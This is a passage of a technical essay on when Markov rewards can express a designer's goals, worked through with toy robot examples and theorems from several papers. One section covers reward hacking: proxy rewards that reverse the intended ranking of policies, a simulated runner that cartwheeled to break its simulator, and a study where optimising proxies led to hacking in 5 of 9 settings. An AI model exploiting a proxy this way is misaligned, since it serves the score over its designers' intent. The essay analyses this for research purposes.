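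A strict priority violates continuity. Suppose Alice cares first about the chance that the robot injures someone, and uses parcels only to break ties. She might try 1 point per parcel and −1,000,000 per injury. The robot will then accept an extra one-in-two-million chance of injury to deliver another parcel, because the parcel adds 1 point and the extra risk lowers the expected score by only half a point. With a larger penalty, the robot will still make this trade, but only for smaller risks. In a known, finite environment, Alice can make the penalty large enough that the reward function picks the right best policy, but it will still rank some of the worse policies in the wrong order.

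Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman (2025), in *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, study preferences like these. If we drop continuity and keep von Neumann and Morgenstern's other conditions, each outcome gets a list of numbers, and we compare the second numbers only if the first ones tie. Shakerinava and colleagues characterise the rewards that correspond to memoryless preferences of this kind, and find that optimal policies keep many of the convenient properties they have with ordinary rewards. Optimal policies under constraints do not.

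Judging by the worst result violates independence. Suppose the robot serves two buildings, and Alice scores it by the lower of the two buildings' average parcel counts. Sending all three parcels to the east building scores 0, and so does sending all three to the west. By independence, choosing between these two plans by coin toss should also score 0, but it scores 1.5, because each building then gets 1.5 parcels on average.

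The task can't be expressed because a Markov reward can never make a coin toss better than both of the options it chooses between. Skalse and Abate explain this kind of failure by saying that the best choice may depend on how much of each reward the agent has already received. But their ranking depends only on averages, so the robot can toss a coin each day without remembering anything.

### Aversion to risk

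Most people would take $900,000 over an even chance of $2 million or nothing, even though the gamble is worth $1 million on average. Economists usually explain this with a curved utility function, in which the second million adds less utility than the first. If the agent makes a single choice and gets a single payment, Alice can use the utility of that payment as the reward, but this is harder when the total builds up over many steps.

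Skalse and Abate proved that if two rewards put all sequences of states and actions in the same order, and the discount is at least 0.5, then one reward's return equals the other's multiplied by a positive number, plus a constant. This kind of transformation, called affine, leaves the attitude to risk unchanged. So a Markov reward cannot reproduce any of the three standard risk-averse utility functions (exponential, isoelastic and quadratic) of another reward's return.

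The proof depends on sequences that switch between two transitions. If the discount is at least 0.5, such sequences can divide the total discounted weight between the two transitions in any proportion, so a function cannot be curved only in gaps between achievable values.

Skalse and Abate say it is unclear whether the theorem needs this limit on the discount, but a small example shows that some limit is necessary. Suppose the discount is 0.1 and three transitions have rewards 0, 1 and 2. The first step at which two sequences differ always decides which has the higher return, because later steps are discounted so heavily. The same is true if the rewards are 0, 2 and 3, so both reward functions put all sequences in the same order, but neither return is an affine transformation of the other. This hardly matters in practice, since discounts are usually at least 0.9.

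The theorem also covers sequences that cannot occur in the environment. If every state can be reached by only one route, Alice can tell from the state how much reward the agent has received so far and adjust the rewards accordingly. Skalse and Abate object that she would need detailed knowledge of the environment, and that her reward would not have the same effect in any other environment.

Their theorem assumes a constant discount, which rules out some goals that a varying discount can express. Suppose Alice values the first job the robot does at 1, the second at 0.5, the third at 0.25 and so on, regardless of how long it waits in between. This is a form of exponential utility. A constant discount of 0.5 can't express it, because it would also halve the value of later jobs with each step of waiting. But Bowling and colleagues let the discount vary by transition, so Alice can halve the value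 of the future after each job and leave it unchanged after waiting. Her preferences satisfy all five conditions.

Other curves fail even then. If Alice values n jobs at the square root of n, the first job adds 1, the second 0.41 and the third 0.32. The factor would therefore have to be 0.41 from the first job to the second and 0.77 from the second to the third. But the step is the same each time, so by temporal indifference the factor should be the same.

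Alice could also penalise variance directly. In an example from Bowling and colleagues, the agent first receives a reward of 0 or 1 with equal probability, then chooses 0 or 1 for its second reward. Suppose Alice's score is the average total minus three times the variance. If the agent always chooses 1, the average is 1.5 and the variance 0.25, for a score of 0.75. If it chooses the opposite of its first reward, the total is always 1, for a score of 1. The best policy therefore depends on the first reward. If the state doesn't record that reward, no Markov reward has the same optimal policy.

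Bowling and colleagues attribute this failure to temporal indifference and say that a richer state fixes the example. But a penalty on variance can also violate independence. With the same score, Alice prefers a certain 2 to a certain 1, but she prefers an even chance of 1 or 0 (a score of −0.25) to an even chance of 2 or 0 (a score of −2).

People also violate independence without calculating any variances. In an example from the economist Maurice Allais, many people prefer a certain $1 million to a lottery with an 89% chance of $1 million, a 10% chance of $5 million and a 1% chance of nothing. They also prefer a 10% chance of $5 million to an 11% chance of $1 million. The second choice is the same as the first, except that an 89% chance of $1 million has become an 89% chance of nothing in both options. Under independence, that change shouldn't affect which option they prefer.

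### Modal tasks

Skalse and Abate call a task modal if it is about what the agent could do, such as "you should always be able to return to the start state", which doesn't require the agent to return. They define a modal reward as one that depends on the state, the action and the environment's transition probabilities.

For every modal reward and every known environment, there is an ordinary reward that ranks policies in the same way, because once the transition probabilities are fixed, the modal reward depends only on the state and action. But a single ordinary reward does this in all environments only if the modal reward is vacuous. This half of the theorem is true by definition, because "vacuous" means that such an ordinary reward exists. The important question is whether natural modal tasks are vacuous.

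Suppose there is a workshop next to a hall. In one building the robot can always go back to the hall, and in another the workshop door locks behind it. Alice gives 1 point for each step of work in the workshop and takes away 2 points for each step spent anywhere from which the robot can't return to the hall. She therefore prefers that the robot go in and work forever in the first building, but stay in the hall in the second. Each of these behaviors produces the same sequence of states and actions in both buildings, so an ordinary reward gives it the same return in both. No ordinary reward can therefore match Alice's preferences in both buildings.

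Because the histories are the same, preferences over histories can't represent what Alice wants, and the five conditions don't come into it.

In a building she knows, Alice can list the rooms with one-way doors and penalise the robot for entering them. Skalse and Abate consider this unsatisfactory because it is laborious and requires a model of the environment, which reinforcement learning is meant to do without. They also explain why someone might want a modal task. If a simulation underestimates a danger, a robot that has learned to avoid states from which it could quickly become unsafe may do better in the real world than one that has only learned to avoid unsafe states.

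### Incomparable values

Completeness allows Alice to be indifferent, but it doesn't allow her to have no view. We can tell the difference by making one option slightly better. If she is indifferent between an apple and a banana, she should prefer the apple plus a dollar to the banana. If she cannot choose between a career in music and a career in law, an extra dollar of salary probably won't settle it.

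In *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*, Abel and colleagues use examples from the philosopher Ruth Chang, who argues that two things can be compared only in some respect. A stick cannot simply be greater than a billiard ball, but it can have greater mass or length. Abel and colleagues conclude that a reward can encode only goals for which everything has a common measure.

Hamidi and Deacon argue that evolution has no such measure. Grass and grasshoppers live in different niches, and there is no fact about which is better. That seems right, but this is about ranking organisms. It doesn't show that a single grasshopper, or a designer with a particular job in mind, has options they can't compare.

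### Are these goals irrational?

A defender of rewards can reply that preferences that break the conditions are irrational, so we lose nothing worth expressing. Psychologists such as Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky showed that people often don't behave as von Neumann and Morgenstern's conditions require. Bowling and colleagues give a similar reply to these findings, saying that how people pursue a goal is separate from the goal itself, and that their theorem assumes goals that can be stated rationally.

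This reply covers at most the first four conditions. Wanting coffee only when you have asked for it is not irrational, and it violates only temporal indifference. Wanting a robot that can always find its way back is not irrational either.

The reply is strongest for independence. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh defend this condition by imagining a coin that has been tossed but whose result is still hidden. If it landed heads, you get the same thing whichever option you chose. If it landed tails, you get the option you chose. So mixing in a shared alternative shouldn't change which option you prefer.

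Suppose Alice tosses a coin each morning and lets her solar-powered robot sit in the sun if it lands heads. If it lands tails, she chooses between the short round and the long round. Before the toss, her best plan is to choose the long round on tails, because the sunny days make up for the power it uses. But once the coin has landed tails, the long round breaks the constraint, so she switches to the short one, even though her plan already accounted for tails.

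Bowling and colleagues describe this as a failure of **sequential consistency**, the principle that what is best after some history shouldn't depend on alternative pasts that never happened. They think this principle is much harder to reject than independence. They compare the failure to people who prefer $110 in 101 days to $100 in 100 days but change their minds when day 100 comes.

The objection is reasonable if Alice has one robot that runs for one day, because a limit on average power use doesn't protect her from a flat battery. But suppose she has a hundred robots that share a battery. About half of them sit in the sun while the other half do the long round, so she gets about 150 parcels and uses no more power than she generates. If every robot did the short round, she would get 100. She has a good reason to stick to the plan after a robot's coin lands tails, because other robots really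 do sit in the sun.

In that case, Alice cares about the total for the whole fleet. She might value each parcel at 1 and a flat battery at −1,000, and those preferences satisfy all four of von Neumann and Morgenstern's conditions. But they violate temporal indifference, because how bad one robot's long round is depends on how much power the fleet has already used. So a reward that depends only on one robot's position and load can't express what Alice wants, even though her preferences are rational.

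The reply works better for strict priorities. If every trip carries some tiny risk of injury, an owner who gave strict priority to avoiding injuries would never send the robot out. An owner who does send it out must accept some risk in exchange for parcels, even if she has never put a number on it, and a finite penalty can express that tradeoff.

Whether a reward can express a task with incomparable values depends on what counts as expressing it. Suppose Alice's robot can deliver parcels in the order people requested them, which is fair, or go to the nearest desk first, which is faster. She ranks one policy above another only if it is both fairer and faster, and otherwise has no view. Any reward that gives positive weight to both fairness and speed expresses her task in the sense that applies to partial orders, because it agrees with every judgment she has made.

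But the reward also settles every case that Alice left open. If she subtracts 1 point for each minute of delay and 10 points for each complaint about unfairness, the robot will accept a complaint to save eleven minutes. Alice never said that it should, and if she thinks that no fixed rate can convert fairness into speed, she would not agree to any other number either.

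## If a task cannot be expressed, is every reward a harmful proxy?

Whatever reward Alice writes for the feed trial, it will get some comparison wrong, and the same is true of her solar-powered delivery robot. It is tempting to conclude that any robot she trains will behave badly. Written out in full, the argument is:

1. The intended task is inexpressible, so every Markov reward over the available state gets at least one of its comparisons wrong.
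2. The agent learns from a Markov reward over the available state.
3. So whichever reward the designer chooses, it disagrees with her intention somewhere.
4. If a reward disagrees with the intention somewhere, an agent that learns from it will behave badly.
5. So whichever reward the designer chooses, the agent will behave badly.

Statement 3 follows from the first two. Statement 5 also needs statement 4, which is false for two reasons.

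Some disagreements are harmless. If Alice thinks two policies are equally good but one earns more reward, the robot will lean towards that one, and she won't mind. If she thinks one is better but they earn the same, the robot might end up with the worse one, although nothing pushes it there. A **reversal** is more serious. The policy Alice ranks strictly lower earns strictly more reward, so training can push the robot from the better policy to the worse one.

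Even a reward that reverses the intended order of two policies does no harm if the agent never ends up with either of them. If a robot always finds the policy with the highest expected return, it doesn't matter how its reward ranks the rest.

Alice can still get an acceptable robot in the feed trial, even though she can't avoid reversals unless her reward gives all four policies the same value. If there were no reversal, V(12) and V(21) would each be at least as large as V(11) and V(22). But V(12) + V(21) always equals V(11) + V(22), so all four values would have to be equal.

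### Copying one acceptable policy

Alice wants one bed to get feed 1 and the other feed 2, and she doesn't mind which. So she can simply decide that the left bed gets feed 1. If she gives the robot 1 point whenever it does what policy 12 would do, and 0 otherwise, the values with γ = 0.9 are:

| Policy | Acceptable? | When it earns a point | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | Yes | At both beds | 10 |
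| 11 | No | At the left bed | 5.26 |
| 22 | No | At the right bed | 4.74 |
| 21 | Yes | Never | 0 |

The only optimal policy is acceptable, but the other acceptable policy ranks last, behind both unacceptable ones. This reward does not express Alice's task, but a robot that maximises it does what she wants.

*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* proves that the trick works in any finite environment, with a reward of 0 for copying the policy and −1 for anything else. If the copied policy is deterministic, any other optimal policy differs from it only in states it never reaches.

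Alice can sometimes leave the robot more freedom than this. Skalse and Abate show exactly which sets of policies a reward can make optimal. Each such set contains every policy that uses only permitted actions, where the designer permits one or more actions in each state. If Alice accepts anything except feed 2 on both beds, she can permit either feed on the left bed and only feed 1 on the right bed. Policies 11 and 21 are then both optimal, and policy 12 is the only acceptable policy she excludes.

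If a task is inexpressible only because Alice is indifferent between alternatives but would not accept a mixture of them, she can pick one and lose nothing. For example, if a robot may circle an obstacle in either direction, she can tell it to go clockwise.

However, Alice has to know which alternative works. Suppose a fallen shelf blocks the clockwise route and she hasn't noticed. A robot rewarded for going clockwise will keep pushing against the shelf, even though she would have been happy for it to go the other way. People mostly use reinforcement learning when they don't know in advance which actions work. If Alice can write down a good action for every state, she can program those actions into the robot and skip the training.

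A second reply is that real agents often stop short of the best policy. Skalse and Abate give this as their reason for defining a task as a ranking of all policies. Suppose the robot starts with policy 21 in the table, which is acceptable and has a value of 0. It then learns to use feed 1 on the left bed, which gives policy 11, with a value of 5.26. If training ends there, the robot has gone from an acceptable policy to an unacceptable one while its score improved. It reaches policy 12 only after the next change, at the right bed.

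It is also hard to predict where training will stop. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* makes no assumption about the path learning takes, because researchers poorly understand the optimisation in modern systems and its results vary widely. It mentions a simulated running robot that learned to cartwheel and scored so far above earlier attempts that it broke the simulator.

In the feed trial this is a minor concern, because any deterministic policy worth more than 5.26 must be policy 12. But in a large environment, a policy can differ from the model in one important state and lose very little reward.

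Finally, a reward can reproduce the intended behavior only if some policy produces that behavior and a reward can single out that policy. No policy over the coffee robot's four states brings coffee only when somebody asked for it. The solar-powered robot's best plan is to decide by coin toss, and no reward can single out that plan.

### A prize and a target

Copying fails completely for some tasks. Suppose a program makes a single decision, whether to give a prize to Ann or Ben, and Alice wants to maximise the smaller of their two chances of getting it. The best policy is a fair coin toss, which scores 0.5. The worst policies are "always Ann" and "always Ben", which both score 0.

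Let r₁ be the reward for choosing Ann and r₂ the reward for choosing Ben. The expected reward is

p r₁ + (1 − p) r₂ = r₂ + p (r₁ − r₂)

This is a straight line in p, so its highest point is at one end. If r₁ is larger, the only optimal policy is "always Ann", and if r₂ is larger, it is "always Ben". So any reward that differs between Ann and Ben makes one of Alice's two worst policies the only optimal one. If the two rewards are equal, every policy is optimal and the program learns nothing.

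Stopping the training early doesn't help either. If the program starts with a fair coin toss and earns a point for choosing Ann, every improvement in its expected reward lowers Alice's score. By the time the chance of choosing Ann reaches 0.8, the score has dropped from 0.5 to 0.2.

This is a small version of judging a policy by its worst result. Skalse and Abate proved that no reward function can express that criterion unless one of the results is never better than the others. In this example, statement 4 is true of any agent that responds to its reward at all.

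Now suppose that Alice has a robot that can deliver up to three parcels a day, and she wants it to average at least two a day. She considers all policies that meet the target equally good, and all others equally bad. No reward expresses this task. A reward that did would have to give one value to every policy that meets the target and a lower value to every policy that doesn't. But the robot can move from delivering nothing to delivering three parcels a day by gradually changing the odds of its actions, and its expected reward then also changes gradually, so it can't jump from one value to the other.

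But a reward of 1 point per parcel never produces a reversal. If one policy earns more points than another, it delivers more parcels on average, so it meets the target whenever the other does. A robot that maximises its points delivers three parcels a day, and Alice is satisfied. The reward's only error is that three parcels earn more than two, when Alice doesn't care about the difference.

A designer who says "at least two" might have a reason not to want three, such as wear on the robot's wheels. In that case the target doesn't include everything she wants, and a reward for parcels may well lead to behavior she doesn't want.

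A second target also changes the result. Suppose the robot takes all three parcels to one of two buildings each day, and Alice wants each building to get at least one parcel a day on average. A daily coin toss gives each building an average of 1.5, which meets both targets. But if the reward is higher for trips to one building, the robot gets the most reward by going there every day, which misses the other building's target. So every reward that distinguishes between the buildings has a reversal.

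### When can a proxy avoid every reversal?

*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* has a name for pairs of rewards with a reversal between them. Let J₁(π) be the expected return of policy π under reward R₁, and J₂(π) its expected return under R₂. The two rewards are **hackable**, relative to an environment and a set of policies, if the set contains policies π and π′ such that

J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′)

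If no such pair exists, the rewards are unhackable. We can think of R₁ as the true reward and R₂ as the proxy, although the definition treats them the same way.

The paper's example is a robot that can clean any combination of an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. If each room is truly worth 1, a proxy that gives 1 point each for the attic and bedroom and nothing for the kitchen has no reversals. A proxy that gives points only for the attic has one, because cleaning the attic earns more than cleaning the other two rooms. Treating the rooms as equal when they aren't can also be safe. If the true values of the attic, bedroom and kitchen are 1, 1.5 and 2, giving 1 point per room causes no reversals. But if the kitchen is worth 3, the attic and bedroom together earn more points than the kitchen alone, although they are worth only 2.5.

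This counts only the eight policies that clean a fixed set of rooms. If the robot can also make random choices, even the proxy that ignores only the kitchen has a reversal. Suppose one policy always cleans just the attic, which gives it a proxy score of 1 and a true score of 1. Another always cleans the kitchen and also cleans the attic on half of all days, which gives it a proxy score of 0.5 and a true score of 1.5.

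The paper proves that this always happens. If the set contains all policies, including random ones, two rewards are unhackable only if one of them gives every policy the same value or both rank all policies in the same order. The abstract mentions only the first case, but the theorem also includes the second, which covers changes such as multiplying a reward by ten.

This is because a policy's value is a weighted sum of its visitation frequencies, with weights set by the reward. If each policy is a point on a map with those frequencies as coordinates, each reward is an even slope across the map. If two slopes face different directions, then from any point away from the edge, some step goes up one and down the other, so the rewards rank the policies at either end of that step in opposite orders. Two rewards avoid this only if their slopes face the same direction, and then they rank all policies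 the same way.

The argument needs only a small region of policy space, so the theorem also applies to many smaller sets of policies, such as all policies within some margin of the best or all nearly deterministic policies. It therefore still holds if we assume that the agent learns well. Among policies that are nearly optimal under the proxy, the proxy must rank some pair in the wrong order, but the difference between them may be too small for anyone to care about.

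The result is different for a finite set of policies, such as all the deterministic ones. As long as at least two of them have different visitation frequencies, every true reward has a proxy that is neither constant nor equivalent to it and that never reverses its ranking of two policies. One way to find such a proxy is to change the true reward gradually into its negative, without passing through a reward that makes all the policies tie. Every strict comparison flips along the way, and the policies in the first one to flip must tie just before it does. The reward at that moment is the proxy, because it ties policies that the true reward ranks differently but has not yet reversed any comparison.

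A hackable proxy need not cause trouble in practice. The paper says that "hackability is far from a guarantee of hacking", and gives the example of a robot that might solve climate change while learning to wash dishes. That policy would earn a low proxy score and a high true one, but the robot is very unlikely to come across it. The paper also reports an experiment by Pan and colleagues, who wrote proxies by hand for several environments and found that optimizing them led to reward hacking in 5 of 9 settings. That is often enough to worry a designer, but less often than we would expect if every reversal caused bad behavior.

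### Extending the result to inexpressible tasks

The theorem assumes that the true task is a Markov reward, so it doesn't directly apply to an inexpressible task. The paper doesn't cover this case, but we can extend the result to it with a short argument of our own.

Suppose Alice ranks policies by a score that can be any continuous function of their visitation frequencies. Continuous means that a small enough change in how the robot spends its time makes only a small change in the score. For example, the score could be the smaller of Ann's and Ben's chances, or the average number of parcels a day, with no credit for more than two.

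Take any reward that doesn't give every policy the same value. Suppose policies X and Y earn the same expected reward, but Alice prefers X.

- If some policy earns more than X and Y, mix a little of it into Y, for example by having the robot follow it on one run in a thousand. Y now earns more than X. But if the share is small enough, Alice still prefers X, so there is a reversal.
- If no policy earns more, then some policy earns less. Mix a little of that one into X. X now earns less than Y, but Alice still prefers X, so again there is a reversal.

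The robot doesn't need to remember which policy it is following on a given run, because there is always a single policy over the state with the same visitation frequencies as the mixture.

So if a reward has no reversals, any two policies with the same expected reward must have the same score. Alice's score therefore depends only on the expected reward, and it never falls as the expected reward rises. If it always rises, the reward expresses her task, so if the task is inexpressible, the score must stay level over some range. Within that range, Alice is indifferent between policies with different expected rewards.

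The task with no credit beyond two parcels passes this test, because its score rises with the number of parcels and then stays level. The prize doesn't pass, because Alice's score first rises and then falls as the expected reward goes up, whether Ann or Ben earns more.

The argument breaks down if the score can jump. Suppose Alice cares first about the risk of injury and uses parcels only to break ties. If the robot loses a point for each injury and earns nothing for parcels, there are no reversals, because she always prefers the policy with the lower risk. But the reward gives the same value to all policies with the same risk, even when Alice prefers one of them for its parcels. It never pushes the robot towards a worse policy, but it gives the robot no reason to deliver anything, since a robot that never leaves the depot earns the maximum.

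The solar-powered robot's power limit also makes Alice's ranking jump, but we can still apply the theorem to part of the map. Among the plans that generate more power than they use, she ranks by parcels alone. By the theorem, any non-constant reward without reversals must rank these plans by parcels too, and because its slope is the same everywhere, it must rank all the other plans the same way. Such a reward gives the long round more than the short round, but Alice prefers the short round because the long one breaks the limit. So every non-constant reward has a reversal.

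### How much can the designer lose?

Skalse and Abate ask, but do not answer, whether the worst-case loss can be limited when a designer replaces several objectives with a single reward. The prize example shows that no useful limit can hold for every task, because its best policy scores 0.5 and every reward allows a policy that scores 0.

If the robot always finds an optimal policy, Alice's unavoidable loss is the difference between the result of the best policy of any kind and that of the best deterministic policy that depends only on the state. Every reward has a deterministic, state-only optimal policy, and the robot might choose it, so no reward can guarantee her a better result than the best such policy. She can guarantee that result by rewarding the robot for following that policy.

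| Task | Best policy of any kind | Best result a reward can guarantee | Does every non-constant reward have a reversal? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feed trial | Acceptable | Acceptable | Yes |
| Prize for Ann or Ben | Smaller chance is 0.5 | Smaller chance is 0 | Yes |
| Solar-powered robot | 1.5 parcels within the power limit | 1 parcel within the power limit | Yes |
| At least two parcels a day | Target met | Target met | No |
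| Fewest injuries, then most parcels | Best available | Best available | No |

The feed trial and the prize both force a reversal on Alice, but she loses nothing in one and everything in the other. So we can't tell how much harm to expect just from knowing that every reward has a reversal.

These guarantees assume that Alice knows which policy to copy and that the robot copies it perfectly. Small failures can matter more than the lost reward indicates. With γ = 0.9, a perfect copy earns 10 points. Suppose the robot takes a wrong turn at its first step on one run in ten, and from then on does whatever the model policy would do from wherever it is. It loses 1 point on each of those runs, so it earns 9.9 on average, which is 99% of the maximum. But on those runs it may spend all its remaining time in rooms that the model policy never enters. In general, if the expected reward is δ below the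 maximum, the share of the robot's discounted time that goes astray can be as large as δ, but no larger. In this example that limit is 10%, ten times the 1% shortfall in reward. With γ = 0.99, the limit would be a hundred times the percentage shortfall.

If Alice's score is continuous, she can make her loss as small as she likes by training the robot to copy the short round closely enough. But a robot that does the short round on 99% of days and the long round on the rest uses slightly more power than it generates, so by her own ranking it is worse than one that sits in the sun.

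Researchers have more results on the loss a proxy can cause when a true reward exists. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* describes one by Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell on proxies that leave out some of the things that matter. If each extra unit of something that matters is worth less than the one before and requires giving up more of the others, then under suitable assumptions optimising such a proxy can make the true reward arbitrarily low.

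A policy that does worse than the best one may still leave the designer better off than before. In *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) compare an agent's performance with a baseline, the value of what would have happened if nobody had deployed the agent. They count performance as detrimental only if it falls below this baseline. To measure how bad a detrimental outcome is, they use a second reference point, the value of events unrelated to human preferences, such as a world in an arbitrary arrangement. A robot that knocks over a vase does slightly worse than the baseline, but it doesn't undo much of what people have built.

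Marklund and colleagues assume that the designer's preferences are a reward function, which she could write down if she had enough time. But even if Alice's task is inexpressible, she can compare having an agent with having none. If she rewards her solar-powered robot for copying the short round, she gets one parcel a day, which is less than the best plan delivers but more than she would get without a robot. However, if she would otherwise have tossed a coin herself to award the prize, a prize program that learns from any reward that distinguishes between Ann and Ben makes things worse.

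### Does the designer need one fixed reward?

Statement 2 of the argument, that the agent learns from a Markov reward over the available state, describes the usual practice, but designers can choose otherwise. It can also be false when people give the rewards themselves. Abel and colleagues cite a finding by MacGlashan and others that the rewards people give tend to depend on the agent's whole policy, not just its current state.

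In *Reward Is Enough* (2021), David Silver, Satinder Singh, Doina Precup and Richard Sutton proposed that maximising a single numerical reward is enough to produce the abilities associated with intelligence, such as perception, language and social skills. Peter Vamplew and colleagues disagreed in *Scalar Reward Is Not Enough* (2022). According to Skalse and Abate, they argue that an agent with several separate rewards can capture important aspects of intelligence that an agent with one reward can't. They draw on biological evidence and qualitative arguments, and also consider which approach is safer and more feasible.

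This dispute is mostly about which abilities an agent would develop. The existence of inexpressible tasks doesn't refute Silver and his colleagues, because an agent could become very capable by maximising some reward even if no reward matches what Alice wants from it. Two of those colleagues, Precup and Singh, also co-wrote *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, which proved that such tasks exist. But Vamplew and his colleagues are right on the narrower point that greater ability wouldn't help Alice if she wants a fair coin toss. A more capable agent with a fixed reward would only learn more quickly to choose Ann every time.

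Having several rewards helps only if the designer combines them in some way other than a weighted sum, since a weighted sum is itself a single reward. Skalse and Abate outline a method that works when Alice's score is a smooth function of several expected rewards. The program estimates each expected reward, works out which small change to its policy would raise the score fastest, makes that change and repeats. At each step this is the same as learning from a weighted sum of the rewards, but the weights change as the policy changes.

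In the prize example, Ann and Ben each have their own reward, and the score is a smoothed version of the smaller of their two chances of getting the prize. If Ann's chance is 0.6, Ben's reward gets more weight, and if it falls to 0.4, hers does, so the program moves back towards 0.5 either way. It settles on a fair coin toss, which would not happen with any fixed pair of weights.

Skalse and Abate only sketch this general method and leave its development to later work. They also point to existing algorithms for constraints, strict priorities and risk aversion. But most methods that learn a reward from human judgments still fit a single Markov reward, so a designer who uses them accepts statement 2, even if she hasn't considered it.

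None of these methods would help the coffee robot, because they change how it chooses among the policies it can follow, and none of those policies depends on the request.

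## Can history or a richer state close the gap?

The coffee robot can track orders with one bit, which it sets to 1 when it hears a request and back to 0 when it hands over a cup. If the designer gives 1 point for handing over a cup while the bit is 1, and nothing otherwise, a trip to the kitchen and back is worth 0.46 when an order is waiting and −0.27 when none is. The robot then fetches coffee only when asked, which it previously could not do.

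In Alice's feed trial, the robot has to remember which feed it used last. She gives it 1 point whenever it switches feeds. With γ = 0.9, policies 12 and 21 earn a point at every step after the first, for a value of 9, while 11 and 22 earn nothing. The equation that made the task inexpressible no longer holds, because the reward for using feed 1 on the left bed can now depend on which feed the right bed got. Bowling and colleagues credit a repair of this example to *Expressing Non-Markov Reward to a Markov Agent* (Abel, Barreto and colleagues, 2022), which used a simple procedure for constructing states.

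A larger state also allows policies Alice has never judged. For example, the robot could use feed 1 on both beds in the first round and then alternate correctly with the feeds swapped. That policy earns 8.1, far more than policies 11 and 22, although it spoils part of the trial. Alice has to decide whether losing 0.9 is a large enough penalty.

### Paying for the change in utility

There is a general recipe for repairs like these. Suppose Alice's preferences over histories satisfy von Neumann and Morgenstern's four conditions, so that some utility function u ranks lotteries over histories by their expected utility. When step t extends history h, Bowling and colleagues define the reward as the change in utility:

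r(t; h) = u(h·t) − u(h)

If we add up these rewards over n steps, everything in the middle cancels:

[u(h₁) − u(ε)] + [u(h₂) − u(h₁)] + … + [u(hₙ) − u(hₙ₋₁)] = u(hₙ) − u(ε)

Here hₖ is the history after k steps and ε is the empty history. Since u(ε) is the same for every policy, the expected total ranks policies exactly as Alice does. The recipe doesn't require temporal indifference, the condition that ruled out the feed trial.

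It also works for the designer who values n jobs at the square root of n. The rewards for the first three jobs are 1, 0.41 and 0.32, which add up to 1.73, the square root of 3.

The sum above has no discount. If the learning algorithm applies a fixed discount γ, Alice can compensate by dividing the reward at step k by γᵏ, counting steps from 0. With γ = 0.9, that multiplies the reward at step 100 by about 38,000, and few learning algorithms work well with rewards on such different scales.

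A bigger difficulty is that u can depend on every detail of the past, so an agent or observer with limited resources may be unable to compute the reward, as Bowling and colleagues note. The recipe is practical only if a short summary m contains everything about the past that matters to Alice, and the robot can update m from the current state and action. The state and m then form a new state over which the reward is Markov. For the square-root goal, m is the number of jobs done so far.

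### Finding a summary that is small enough

Bacchus, Boutilier and Grove automated this step in *Rewarding Behaviors* (1996). The designer writes the history-dependent rewards in a formal language, and their algorithm constructs an equivalent decision process with Markov rewards, which standard methods can solve.

That requires a designer who can state the rule. Gaon and Brafman consider an agent that only receives the rewards and must infer what they depend on. They combined two standard learning algorithms, Q-learning and R-max, with methods that infer an automaton, which is a finite set of memory states with rules for moving between them. They tested four combinations and proved that some variants converge to an optimal policy in the limit, but the proof doesn't bound how long an agent needs in practice.

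A finite set of memory states is also too small for some goals. Reward machines, which attach a reward function to each memory state, cannot count, according to *Expressive Reward Synthesis with the Runtime Monitoring Language* (Donnelly, Ferrando and Belardinelli, 2025). Suppose a robot may take any number of cups out of a cupboard and must put them all back. A machine with ten memory states has to use the same state for two different numbers of cups between 0 and 10. Once the robot has put back the smaller number, the machine can't tell whether any cups are still missing. If the robot can have at most five cups out, six memory states are enough.

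Donnelly and colleagues get around the limit by letting the memory store variables. In one of their examples, an agent that moves some distance north must next move the same distance south. But the number of possible memory states may then be infinite, so a table with one row per state no longer works in general.

Storing a single number can also enlarge the state space more than it seems to. Suppose Alice is risk-averse and cares about the utility U of the robot's total reward. The robot stores its total so far, c, and she replaces each reward r with U(c + r) − U(c). If rewards are 0 or 1 and there is no discount, the total has only 21 possible values after 20 steps. But if the total is discounted with γ = 0.9, no two sequences of rewards have the same total, so there are 2²⁰ possible values, about a million. Storing the exact total then amounts to storing the whole sequence of rewards.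 In practice, a designer would round the total or train a neural network to treat similar totals alike, and either would make the repair approximate.

### One extra number per objective

Pitis (2023), in *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards*, has a case where a small memory is exact. At each step an agent either works or plays. Play earns 0.5 with a discount of 0.5, because its pleasures are mostly immediate. Work earns 0.3 with a discount of 0.9. If we add up the two discounted totals, we get:

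| Plan | Value |
|---|---|
| Play forever | 1.00 |
| Work forever | 3.00 |
| Play once, then work forever | 3.20 |
| Play twice, then work forever | 3.18 |

The best plan is to play once and then work. But an agent with no memory is in the same position the next day, so if it replans with the same weights, it plays every day, which is the worst plan in the table.

Pitis proves that this problem is general. He assumes that the combined preferences satisfy von Neumann and Morgenstern's conditions, that today's plan for tomorrow matches tomorrow's choice, and that the combined preferences rank two options equally whenever every separate objective does. Under these assumptions, the combined discount must equal the discount of each objective. If the objectives' discounts differ, no Markov reward can combine them, even though each objective has its own Markov reward.

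Storing the full history would fix this, but Pitis notes that the number of states could then grow exponentially with the length of the history. His own solution stores one number per objective. At each step, the agent multiplies that number by the objective's discount divided by the combined discount, and uses the result to weight the objective's reward. If the combined discount is 0.9, the weight on work stays at 1, and the weight on play shrinks by a factor of 0.5/0.9 at each step:

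| Step | Reward for play | Reward for work | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.30 | Play |
| 2 | 0.28 | 0.30 | Work |
| 3 | 0.15 | 0.30 | Work |

The agent now plays once and works from then on.

This memory also ties later decisions to weights chosen at the start. After a hundred days, the agent still works because the weight on play shrank long ago, even if its owner cares about play as much as ever. Pitis therefore suggests letting the old weights fade. In his example, the owner gradually comes to value occasional play. With slight fading, the agent plays once, works for 50 steps, and then plays every tenth step. By the standards of the first day, this plan is worth 3.198, compared with 3.200 for working forever after the first step.

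### Memory that the robot needs after training

An ordinary agent no longer needs rewards once it has finished learning. Vamplew and Foale (2026) point out in *Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning With Augmented States Requires Rewards After Deployment* that an agent still needs them if its policy depends on the reward it has accumulated.

Their example, put in terms of parcels, is a robot that makes two deliveries a day. The first brings four parcels to the east or west building at random. The robot then chooses which building gets the next four. Alice scores each day by the lower of the two buildings' parcel counts. If the robot knows where the first delivery went, it sends the second to the other building and scores 4 every day. If it doesn't know, it picks the wrong building half the time and scores 2 on average.

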